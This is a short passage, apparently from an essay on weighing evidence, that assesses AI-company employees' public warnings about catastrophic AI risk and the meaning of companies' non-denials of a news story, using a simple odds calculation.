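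Sincere testimony shows what the speaker believes, but a reader still has to judge how reliable that belief is. In September 2026 several Anthropic employees said publicly that AI of the kind they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Newport (2026) replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that making language models larger won't be nearly enough. He was disputing their forecast, which depends on future technology as well as on what they have seen at work. Colleagues who have seen and discussed the same tests also don't have independent opinions, so the twentieth worried employee adds much less evidence than the first.

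In the replies that Mills quotes, neither company denied the story. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The lack of a denial is some evidence that the story is true, but a company may not know what its employees have told a reporter, or may not want to contradict them in public. If a company would deny a false story only 30% of the time and would never deny a true one, the lack of a denial multiplies the odds that the story is true by only about 1.4.
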